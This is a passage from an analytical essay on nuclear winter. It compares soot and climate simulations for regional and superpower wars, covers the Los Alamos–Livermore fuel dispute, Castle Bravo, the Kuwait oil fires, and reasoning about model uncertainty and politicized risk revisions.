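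Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) used six crop models to simulate harvests in the 5 Tg case. World production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans fell by about 12% in the worst year, four times the largest drop on record. Food reserves and trade could largely make up for the first bad year, but not for several in a row. Xia and colleagues (2022) added fisheries and livestock, and assumed that countries would stop trading food. For 5 Tg, they estimated that about 255 million people would be without food by the end of the second year. *Extinction of the human species* quotes their better-known figures of over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The first figure is for a war with more than twice as many weapons as the standard case, and much larger weapons. Both figures depend heavily on the assumption that trade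 would stop, which is a guess about what governments would do.

In 2025 a group at Penn State University simulated maize production over the ten years after each of six hypothetical nuclear wars, which put from 5 to 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. According to Firstpost, they adjusted a farming simulation for dim light, cold and the extra ultraviolet radiation that a damaged ozone layer would let through. Simulated annual production fell by about 7% in the smallest case and 80% in the largest.

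Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, moved the regional war to the border between Ukraine and Russia. They simulated the release of 5 Tg of soot directly into the stratosphere, using the UK Earth System Model, which none of the earlier studies described here had used. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, Russia by about 5°C and the United States by about 4°C. Rainfall on mid-latitude cropland fell by about 40%. According to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, these effects would last about six years.

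Ranjithkumar and colleagues explain their choice of 5 Tg in the supplement to the study. About 30 million people live in the region, 70% of them in towns. The researchers count only the people in towns and assume 11 tonnes of fuel for each. They assume that 4% of this fuel becomes soot and that a fifth of the soot is lost early. This gives 4.7 to 10 Tg of soot, allowing for uncertainty in the fuel. They then assume that 30 to 70% of the urban fuel lies where the bombs start fires, which lowers the range to 1.4 to 7.1 Tg.

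That last share is hard to believe for a war on a front line. A hundred fires of 13 square kilometres each would cover only 0.2% of the region, so to reach it the attackers would have to aim nearly every bomb at a crowded city district. The study's fallout estimate, however, assumes that the bombs are spaced evenly across the region, which has an average of 49 people per square kilometre. With that spacing, the fires would burn the fuel of about 64,000 people and, on the study's other assumptions, make about 0.02 Tg of soot. The study is useful for showing what 5 Tg would do at that latitude, but gives little reason to expect that much soot from such a war.

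The early temperatures in the table below are for land in the middle of a continent or in the northern mid-latitudes, while most of the later ones are global averages, which include the slow-cooling ocean.

| Study | War | Type of simulation | Soot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS (1983) | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | One column of air, no ocean | About 70 Tg, mostly at low altitude | Land at −20°C after a month |
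| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov (1983) | US–Soviet | Coarse three-dimensional climate model, shallow ocean | 150 Tg of smoke | Land far below freezing |
| TTAPS (1990) | US–Soviet | Review of several climate models | A range | Northern land 10–20°C colder in summer |
| Robock (2007) | US–Russia | Three-dimensional, full ocean | 150 Tg | 7–8°C colder for years |
| Robock (2007) | India–Pakistan, 100 bombs | Three-dimensional, full ocean | 5 Tg | More than 1°C colder |
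| Mills (2014) | India–Pakistan, 100 bombs | Three-dimensional, full ocean, atmospheric chemistry | 5 Tg | Up to 1.6°C colder |
| Coupe (2019) | US–Russia | 66 layers, growing particles | 150 Tg | Like 2007, but colder at first |
| Toon (2019) | India–Pakistan, 250 bombs | Three-dimensional, full ocean | 16–36 Tg | 2–5°C colder |
| Jägermeyr (2020) | India–Pakistan, 100 bombs | Six crop simulations | 5 Tg | Main crops down 12% in the worst year |
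| Xia (2022) | Six wars | Crops, fisheries, livestock | 5–150 Tg | 255 million to over 5 billion without food |
| Ranjithkumar and colleagues (2026) | Ukraine–Russia, 100 bombs | UK Earth System Model | 5 Tg | Northern hemisphere 1°C colder in the first year |

Most of the studies in the table took their soot estimates from earlier work or assumed an amount, then worked out the consequences. None simulated a burning city. TTAPS in 1983 and Toon's group in 2019 estimated their own soot, but they assumed how much of the fuel would burn and how much soot each kilogram of burned fuel would produce.

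### Los Alamos simulates the fire

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated such a fire in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They kept the war of 100 bombs and used the same family of climate models as Mills, but calculated the soot instead of assuming it. One program simulated the fire spreading through the streets and the smoke rising into the air. They ran it once with the buildings collapsed into rubble and once with them standing. The standing city burned more fiercely and produced a stronger plume, so they treated it as the worst case.

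Even then, only about 0.2 Tg of soot reached the upper atmosphere. Reisner (2018) reports that the fires made 3.69 Tg in all, not far short of Toon's figure, but most of it stayed low enough for the weather to remove. Temperature changes were small, brief, and mostly around the Arctic. The group concluded that this war would cause no nuclear winter.

The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with the older assumption, which puts 5 Tg of soot at heights of about 9 to 13 kilometres. Temperature and rainfall then changed about as much as in the earlier studies. This shows that Los Alamos and Rutgers would predict much the same weather from the same soot, but they disagree about how much soot gets that high.

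The real gap is wider than the one between 5 Tg and 0.2 Tg. The Los Alamos fire simulation turned all the carbon in the burned fuel into soot, at a kilogram of soot per kilogram of fuel. The National Academies point out that this gives an upper limit on soot for the amount of fuel burned, since real fires turn most of their carbon into gas. Toon's 2019 study used 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. At that rate, the Los Alamos result would have been about 0.004 Tg instead of 0.2 Tg.

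Toon's soot yield may be too high. A recent compilation puts the yield from burning buildings at 7.7 grams per kilogram, and forest fires make about half a gram. Burning oil makes around 40 or 50 grams, so a city with large fuel depots could exceed the figure for buildings. At 7.7 grams, the 5 Tg estimate would fall to 1.9 Tg. That would still be a lot of soot, so most of the disagreement must come from differences in fuel and height.

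### Fuel, firestorms and moisture

Toon's group estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person, or 160 kilograms per square metre at a density of about 14,500 people per square kilometre. Researchers at Los Alamos used about 10 kilograms per square metre. They argued that Indian and Pakistani cities are largely concrete and lack the fuel that the firestorms of Hiroshima and Hamburg needed.

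In 2019 Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos paper. They wrote that the fire it simulated was "not typical of the type of mass fire likely to result" from an attack on crowded cities, so the paper might greatly underestimate the smoke. They argued that the weapons would fall on dense districts, which would burn in firestorms. Reisner's group replied with a new simulation that had over 70 times as much fuel, about 730 kilograms per square metre. They described the fire as a firestorm but still found that little soot rose high.

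In 2020, Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated the smoke plume with a weather model and fed the result into a global climate model, varying the fuel, wind and humidity. When 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre burned completely, the soot rose even higher than earlier studies had assumed, and the climate cooled. With only 10 kilograms per square metre, the soot stayed in the lower and middle troposphere, rain soon removed it, and there was no global effect.

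So the Livermore researchers could reproduce either side's answer by changing the fuel. They also found that the plume stopped much lower in air with half the humidity or none. The Los Alamos fire simulation had left out latent heating, the heat that water releases as it condenses. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps published "Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere". The National Academies cite it and two other papers, one of them Livermore's, for the conclusion that moisture can raise a plume by several kilometres.

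| | Rutgers and Colorado | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | About 160 kg in a dense city | About 10 kg, later about 730 kg | Varied, including 10 kg and 160 kg |
| Firestorm | Assumed | None at 10 kg | Depends on the fuel |
| Heat from condensing moisture | Not calculated, as the soot starts high up | Left out | Included |
| Soot reaching the upper atmosphere | About 5 Tg | About 0.2 Tg | From almost none to about 5 Tg |

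The finding about moisture weakens the Los Alamos reply more than the original paper. At 10 kilograms of fuel, Livermore's simulation included moisture and still showed no global effect, so the 2018 result holds for a city with that little to burn. At 730 kilograms, the missing heat could be enough to send the smoke higher, so a dry simulation in which smoke stays low is weak evidence about a real firestorm. The case against nuclear winter from 100 small bombs therefore depends on whether the cities have as little fuel as Los Alamos assumed.

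### How much is there to burn?

The usual conditions for a firestorm come from a 1965 study of Second World War fires: at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, wind below 3.6 metres a second and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. These conditions are less certain than they look. The 39 kilograms is the estimate for Hiroshima, which had the least fuel of the firestorms studied. Hamburg had between 146 and 195 kilograms per square metre, and its smoke rose to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres.

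The 5 Tg case in effect combines the burned area of Hiroshima with the fuel of Hamburg. With Hiroshima's own fuel, the multiplication at the start of this section gives about 1 Tg. Also, not every atomic bomb starts a firestorm. The fire in Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because of hills, gaps between buildings and a shortage of fuel.

Surveys of modern buildings don't clearly favour either side. In the early 1990s researchers listed the contents and burnable structure of homes in Kanpur, a large city in northern India, and found an average of 30 kilograms of burnable material per square metre of floor. If three-storey houses like these cover 40% of the land, the city holds 36 kilograms per square metre of land, just short of the supposed threshold. If five-storey houses cover half the land, it holds 75. Both figures are well above the 10 kilograms of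 Los Alamos and well below 160. Denser districts, warehouses and fuel depots would raise the figure, and rubble that smothers the fire would lower the amount that burns. Fuel per person also varies within a city. One study of Washington, D.C., found a range from 3 to 38 tonnes, depending on land use.

A city fire that doesn't become a firestorm may still send soot high into the atmosphere. Toon and colleagues argued in 2019 that a conflagration, a fire with a front that moves with the wind, might eventually consume fuel and lift smoke about as effectively as a firestorm. The fire only has to carry soot into the middle or upper troposphere, because sunlight can then lift it higher, a process called self-lofting. Sunlight has lifted smoke from large wildfires in this way. Livermore's low-fuel case shows the limit of the argument, since rain can clear the smoke before it rises far.

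On this evidence, an injection between the two published figures seems more likely than either, with large differences from city to city. No one has measured the fuel in the likely target districts well enough for a more precise estimate.

### How long the soot stays

The teams agree about the climate except on how long the soot would stay in the stratosphere. Mills's group calculated that it would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting mass. In Livermore's climate model it took two to three years. After five years, 56% of the soot would remain with a decay time of 8.7 years, but only 14% with one of 2.5 years. Robock and colleagues wrote in their 2023 history that later studies, including Livermore's, had found "very similar results" to theirs. That is reasonable for the depth of the cooling but not for its length, which matters greatly for famine because food stocks can cover one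 bad harvest more easily than five.

One source of doubt is what the smoke contains. Most simulations treat it as pure soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly and so rises quickly to heights where it lasts longest. Real smoke also contains organic particles. If these make up most of the smoke, it may rise less and fall out sooner. They also block sunlight, however. Adding 15 Tg of organic particles to 5 Tg of soot increased the first-year loss of sunlight by about 20% in one study and 75% in another. Leaving them out could therefore make the simulated cold too long and too mild.

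### From 100 bombs to thousands

The same question about fuel applies to the 150 Tg of soot behind the largest famine figures. Robock's and Coupe's groups started from that amount without simulating the fires. In a review of studies published up to 2020, Scouras and colleagues name the Los Alamos and Livermore papers as the examples of work that uses modern simulations to trace the effects of fire and smoke on the climate. Both papers concern India and Pakistan. American and Russian weapons have yields many times larger than 15 kilotons and would set larger areas alight. The cities differ too. A detailed inventory published in 1991 put the average fuel in American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, including open space, and at 44 in industrial districts. The average is below Hiroshima's and the industrial figure is slightly above it, so the soot from a war between the United States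 and Russia would depend heavily on which parts of each city burned.

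## Model uncertainty and how to reason with it

Published soot estimates for the same war of 100 small bombs range from about 0.2 to 5 Tg. Any such estimate may be wrong for three reasons. Its inputs may be wrong. The calculation may omit or misrepresent a physical process, which is model uncertainty. The argument as a whole may also be unsound, perhaps because of an unnoticed arithmetic error or gap in the underlying theory. A survey of combustible material in Lahore would improve the inputs, but it wouldn't reveal a missing process or a mistake that every research group shares.

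### Uncertain inputs

To estimate a soot injection, researchers multiply roughly six quantities: the number of bombs that set cities on fire, the area each one burns, the fuel per square metre, the share of the fuel that burns, the soot from each kilogram burned, and the share of the soot that reaches the upper atmosphere. Suppose they know each quantity only to within a factor of 2 in either direction. If all six errors pointed the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. But if the errors are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition, and the combined error grows with the square root of the number of factors:

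combined factor = exp(√6 × ln 2) ≈ 5.5

If each quantity is uncertain by a factor of 3, the combined factor is exp(√6 × ln 3), or about 15.

A best estimate of 1 Tg with a factor of 5.5 either way gives a range of 0.18 to 5.5 Tg, which includes both published figures. Fairly modest uncertainty in each input can therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between those figures, although that gap comes mostly from fuel and plume height.

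By the same arithmetic, measuring the fuel load would help most. The rival fuel figures of 10 and 160 kilograms per square metre are a factor of 4 below and above 40. If fuel is uncertain by a factor of 4 and the other five quantities by a factor of 2 each, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 8. Learning the exact fuel load would reduce it to 4.7, while learning any one of the others exactly would reduce it only to 7.1.

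The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. In Livermore's simulations, cities with more fuel also sent their smoke higher. If the amount of fuel, the share of it that burns and the share of smoke that reaches the upper atmosphere rise and fall together, six factor-of-2 uncertainties combine to a factor of about 11 instead of 5.5.

### Missing processes and shared assumptions

Varying the inputs of a simulation can't show what the simulation leaves out. The Los Alamos group's fire simulation left out condensing moisture, so running it with different fuel loads could not have shown how condensation lifts a plume. The usual remedy is to compare several groups' results, but their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that their errors could be independent.

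Suppose each of five groups has a one-in-five chance of overlooking some important process. If they work independently, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five took their treatment of the smoke from the same earlier paper, the chance is still one in five, and a sixth group that used the same treatment would not lower it.

Most real cases lie in between. If n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

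σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten studies provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more studies would never raise that number above two.

Much of the nuclear winter literature has this weakness, since many studies start from the same 5 or 150 Tg of soot and many share authors. The National Academies found that predictions about the ocean rely on a single Earth system model, a climate model that also simulates chemistry and living things. Los Alamos confirmed the cooling from 5 Tg, but it used the same family of climate models as earlier studies. The 2026 study of a war on the border of Ukraine and Russia is better evidence on this point because its British climate model has a different development history.

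### Doubt about the whole argument

An assessment that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The overall risk is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The assessment supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is. Then

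P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny the top ones do. They also examine the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance of making dangerous strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of containing one.

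The Brookhaven argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions of the same kind. But nobody could be alive to observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example of confidence. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure.

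### The term nobody can estimate

The obvious objection is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. With a stated risk of one in a billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the result depends almost entirely on it:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

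Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest term to estimate, and that for the Large Hadron Collider people have "very little idea" what it should be. The Brookhaven case shows that an unsound argument for safety can have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

The formula therefore can't produce a risk estimate by itself, but it is still useful as a check. Anyone who defends a figure of one in a billion, and admits a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, must also believe that catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument failed, and should have a separate reason for believing it. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave such reasons in their 2008 paper on black holes. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would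 already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. This is much more convincing than 10⁻⁴⁰, because an error about evaporation would not affect the evidence from the stars.

Nobody in the nuclear winter dispute relies on probabilities as small as these, but the formula still applies. The Los Alamos conclusion is that 100 small bombs would cause no nuclear winter. A reader might think this conclusion has a 30% chance of being unsound, and that serious cooling would have a one-in-three chance in that case. That leaves a 10% risk of serious cooling. The same doubts about a rival argument that implies a 90% chance of serious cooling would lower the estimate to 73%. Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what one would believe without it.

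### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues' most dramatic example of a failed calculation is Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test that yielded 15 megatons, more than twice the prediction. Like Bostrom, they blame neglected reactions in lithium-7, the more common of lithium's two stable isotopes.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that this explanation is false. Both work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. The laboratory did know little about lithium-7 in 1954. Between March and July of that year, its estimate of how readily fast neutrons turn the isotope into tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. But when the laboratory recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Livermore got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault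 in the original calculations, perhaps in their description of how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think nobody may ever fully understand the real reason.

Castle Bravo is therefore still an example of a serious calculation that failed, and it is more worrying because 70 years later the laboratory responsible can't explain the failure. The lithium story also shows that agreement between sources can be weak evidence. It appears in Los Alamos's internal documents, popular histories and the literature on catastrophic risk, but none of these is an independent check of the story.

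In *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a history written for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found that the high yield was also not what put the islanders in danger. Before the test, the designers had calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons and described it as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The task force's policy was to protect people against the largest possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion.

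Even so, fallout reached inhabited atolls. At a briefing around midnight before the test, officers specifically considered Rongelap and concluded that no fallout should get there. The important high-altitude winds blew within about 10 degrees of the forecast. But the fallout came from the upper part of the cloud, which spread so widely that Kunkle and Ristvet think it would have contaminated the atolls even at the predicted yield. The planners were wrong about the islands despite having a good wind forecast and a cautious limit on the yield.

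### The Kuwait oil fires

Large fires can test parts of the nuclear winter theory without a nuclear war. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces began setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells. On television, Carl Sagan compared the likely effects to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer". He expected crop failures in South Asia and perhaps across much of the northern hemisphere. Discover (1992) reports that Turco had calculated that a significant amount of smoke might rise to just below the stratosphere. The main worry was that the smoke would cool the Tibetan plateau and shut off the monsoon.

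According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, however, the British Meteorological Office and researchers at Livermore thought the smoke would have only a small effect on global temperatures. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a Californian think tank, correctly predicted that most of the smoke would rise only two miles.

*Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reports measurements from two aircraft that flew through the smoke in May and June 1991. Hobbs and Radke found no smoke above about 6 kilometres, whereas the stratosphere over the Gulf begins at about 13. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight in parts of the region, and Kuwait was at times far colder than normal, but the monsoon didn't disappear.

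Some of the forecast's inputs were wrong. Only 0.3 to 0.6% of the burned fuel became soot in the combined plumes, while the latest nuclear winter calculations assumed 3 to 10% for burning oil. The forecasters also got some processes wrong. Salty water came up with the oil and turned some plumes white, so the smoke as a whole absorbed less sunlight than expected. The particles also took up water readily, so clouds and rain removed them within days. According to Discover, researchers of every persuasion had expected black smoke that repelled water. Even the forecasters who got the height right had therefore made some wrong assumptions about the smoke.

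It is less clear how much the lack of cooling from the Kuwait fires counts against nuclear winter. Sagan had said in a Los Angeles Times editorial that the fires could demonstrate the theory, according to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992). Anyone who would have taken a cold summer as evidence for the theory should take the lack of one as evidence against it. But Turco said afterwards that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant", because the fires made less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war would.

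Turco has a point about height. Hobbs and Radke found that the fires were too weak to push smoke through the stable layers of air above the Gulf, so the fires couldn't show how high a firestorm would lift it. But the fires did provide a test of soot yield. Pools of burning oil probably resemble the oil fires of a nuclear war better than burning wells do, and two such pools turned 1.6% and 2.8% of their fuel into soot. The nuclear winter calculations used an average of 6%, with oil supplying about a third of all the soot. Replacing 6% with the average of the two pools would lower the total by about a fifth, a far smaller correction than the failure of Sagan's forecast might suggest.

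### Smoke that did rise

Self-lofting was weak in Kuwait but much stronger in Canada. On 12 August 2017, wildfires in British Columbia created five storm clouds that carried smoke to about 12 kilometres, according to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado. Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, reported that the smoke rose to 23 kilometres within two months and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. Their simulations matched the rate of ascent when they assumed that 2% of the smoke was black carbon. Researchers had predicted this effect in the 1980s but had never observed it before.

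The fire confirmed that sunlight can lift smoke that is already high up, and it showed that a forest fire can get smoke that high with the help of storm clouds. It did not show how high a burning city would send its soot, so Robock went too far when he told Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* that the fire "validates previous nuclear winter research". The amounts of smoke are also very different. Robock and his colleagues estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would make 25,000 times as much smoke as the Canadian fires. By that comparison, even the 5 Tg case involves about 800 times as much.

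The observations also showed that the smoke stayed in the stratosphere for 40% less time than a standard simulation had calculated. The simulation had left out chemical reactions in sunlight that destroy the organic part of smoke. Toon accepted in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that the cooling of a nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than simulations had predicted.

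Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 went higher still, to about 35 kilometres. *Smoke-charged vortex doubles hemispheric aerosol in the middle stratosphere* attributes this unexpected path to a spinning mass of air that the smoke created and maintained by absorbing sunlight. Damany-Pearce, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Australian wildfires cause the largest stratospheric warming since Pinatubo*, found that the smoke warmed the lower stratosphere to temperatures last seen in the early 1990s. Soot from burning cities might stay up longer if it formed such vortices, while the loss of organic material would have the opposite effect. Researchers learned about both processes from real smoke, after more than 30 years of simulations.

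### What the National Academies would and wouldn't estimate

The National Academies committee that reported in 2025 described four nuclear scenarios for other researchers to simulate: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a more moderate exchange of 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation. It assumed that countries would use about half their stockpiles. The committee traced the effects from the explosions through fire, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society, and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step.

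The committee considered climate simulations relatively robust. It found the greatest uncertainty in fire and its emissions, where researchers lack good data on urban fuel and on how rubble burns, and in the effects on food supplies and society, which depend on how people behave. It also called the removal of smoke particles by rain "a major unknown".

Its claim that overall uncertainty always grows along the chain is a good rule of thumb, but a step can also reduce the error from the step before. On the Academies' curve, 40 Tg of soot removes only about 1.6 times as much sunlight as 20 Tg. A factor-of-2 error in the amount of soot therefore becomes an error of about a factor of 1.6 in the lost sunlight, not counting any uncertainty that this step adds.

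The committee ran no simulations and didn't estimate the outcome of any of its four war scenarios. It wrote that gaps in data, understanding and tested simulations "fundamentally constrain" precise estimates, and proposed that research groups run their simulations on identical inputs. Those gaps are a good reason not to publish a single number, but a weaker reason not to publish a range. Even a very wide range, with its assumptions stated, would have shown readers whether the committee thought 5 Tg from a regional war was plausible or far-fetched. The committee itself found it paradoxical that the need for policy is greatest where the uncertainty is largest.

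### Deciding when the range runs from near zero to billions

An official may still have to make a decision when estimates range from almost no effect to billions of deaths. Considering only the most likely outcome is a poor way to decide. Suppose a war has a 10% chance of causing a famine that kills 2 billion people and a 90% chance of causing no famine. The most likely number of famine deaths is zero, but the average weighted by probability is 200 million.

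*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that risk managers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities. They have to work with these whenever doing nothing is one of the options, because waiting for a better estimate is also a choice.

The official often only needs to know whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose that food reserves would save 10 million lives in such a famine, and that the same money spent elsewhere would save 1,000 lives for certain. The reserves are the better choice if the chance of famine is above 1 in 10,000. If the war has a 1% chance of happening while the reserves last, and a 10% chance of causing famine if it happens, the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. The disputed 10% could fall almost to 1% without changing the decision.

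This reasoning can justify almost any expense to prevent a harm with a tiny probability, as long as the imagined harm is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. It would matter here if the chance of famine after a nuclear war were one in a trillion, but the evidence doesn't justify confidence that the chance is anywhere near that low.

Which figure is cautious also depends on the decision. The Castle Bravo task force recognised this when it used one yield to protect people and another to protect equipment. A country that imports most of its food should prepare for the upper end of the soot range. A defence planner who counts on the fear of nuclear winter to restrain an enemy should consider the lower end, because the enemy may not be afraid. Governments have mostly done neither. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) found, from public information, that their interest in nuclear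 winter has stayed low even though studies of regional wars predict severe effects. In practice, governments are planning for the low end of the range without having argued for it.

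## Political pressure on revised risk estimates

Researchers lowered their estimates of nuclear winter in 1986 and raised them in 2007, and in 2018 a weapons laboratory cut the estimate for a regional war to almost nothing. Each change suited somebody, but a revision is politicized only when the estimate, or the way someone presents it, changes because of what its makers or users want and not because of new evidence. A company may play down a danger to sell a product, or a campaigner may exaggerate one to win a treaty.

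### Telling a politicized revision from a correction

Scientists also revise estimates for good reasons, so it helps to ask three questions about any revision. Did new evidence or the discovery of a mistake come before it? Did the people responsible announce it and give reasons others could check? Did they look as hard for errors that made the risk seem too small as for those that made it seem too large?

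One-sided scrutiny can mislead even when every correction is right. Suppose an estimate is accurate overall but contains ten mistakes, five that each raise it by a factor of 1.2 and five that each lower it by the same factor. A critic who fixes only the five that raise it will divide the estimate by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, leaving it at about 40% of the true value.

People can also disagree honestly about what an estimate is for. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, observed that the scientists who raised the alarm in 1983 were trying to show that the worst might happen, while their critics wanted an estimate of the most likely outcome. The historian Spencer Weart, writing for the American Institute of Physics, traces the same split to 1939, when Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were trying to find out whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play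 down the possibility, and Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions.

### Sagan's threshold

Carl Sagan, one of the five TTAPS authors, took their results to the public in the Sunday supplement *Parade* on 30 October 1983, before the scientific paper appeared on 23 December. *Parade* reached more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. In his article, *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) wrote that exploding only 100 megatons over cities, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, would bring cold and darkness almost as severe as a war of 5,000 megatons. He concluded that the threshold for nuclear winter was "very low".

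Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, put the threshold at which nuclear war could cause a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and urged governments to cut their arsenals below it. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so this meant cutting them by around 90% or more.

Critics objected that publicity for the findings was arranged before the paper was published. According to *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile article published in Reason in May 1985, the organisers of the conference that launched the findings hired a public relations firm in April 1983, eight months before the paper came out, and the campaign cost $100,000. Sagan answered that more than 100 scientists had already scrutinised the results. Almost 100 had met to discuss them in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983.

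That review did find an error. Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist at Livermore, said that the draft had used a war of 10,000 megatons as its baseline and had got the density of the smoke wrong by a factor of two. TTAPS corrected the density and also halved the size of the baseline war. According to Martin, the two changes cancelled out, so the baseline cooling stayed the same. Correcting the density was a proper response to criticism, but the choice of a smaller war is harder to judge, because it was closer to what other studies assumed but also preserved the main result.

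The threshold had much weaker support. The 100-megaton case involved 1,000 bombs on a vast number of cities, each the right size to burn well, and Martin thought any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities. Reason pointed out that the baseline war had about 2,000 explosions over cities, only twice as many, and that TTAPS had assumed twice as much combustible material per unit area in the smaller war. If each bomb burned the same area, both wars would burn the same total amount of material. An attack confined to city centres might well meet denser fuel, but then the danger depends on the targets at least as much as on the number of warheads.

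Sagan told readers of *Foreign Affairs* that the threshold was crude and held only for something like the existing mix of weapons, but he did not give readers of *Parade* that warning. Later researchers discounted or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. The new calculations gave grounds for alarm, but not for a firm-sounding threshold that happened to support deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

Sagan handled errors in both directions better. He began the *Foreign Affairs* article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters". He disclosed that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%, for instance from 40°C to 30°C, and that he was leaving this out "to provide a small margin of safety". Building a safety margin into a scientific figure mixes a policy choice with a prediction, but he told his readers that he had done it. He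 also left out effects that would keep the soot in the air for longer, which later simulations showed to matter a great deal.

### Nuclear autumn and the critics

*Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) predicted milder cooling than TTAPS had, and people soon called it "nuclear autumn". The revision was an ordinary correction that followed new simulations with three-dimensional climate models, and Thompson and Schneider published their reasons for it. But some people took the milder name to mean that the theory had collapsed. Thompson and Schneider resisted that reading, according to Martin, and the American Institute of Physics describes the autumn they expected as "ruinous". The name therefore changed opinion more than the new evidence justified.

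Edward Teller, the best-known of the critics, was a founder of Livermore and a strong supporter of nuclear arms. In 1983 he called the projections "premature", and his associates at the laboratory thought that they might be two or three times too severe, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. Ross notes that Teller accused Sagan of propaganda but did not directly deny that the climate might cool, arguing instead that nobody knew enough to say.

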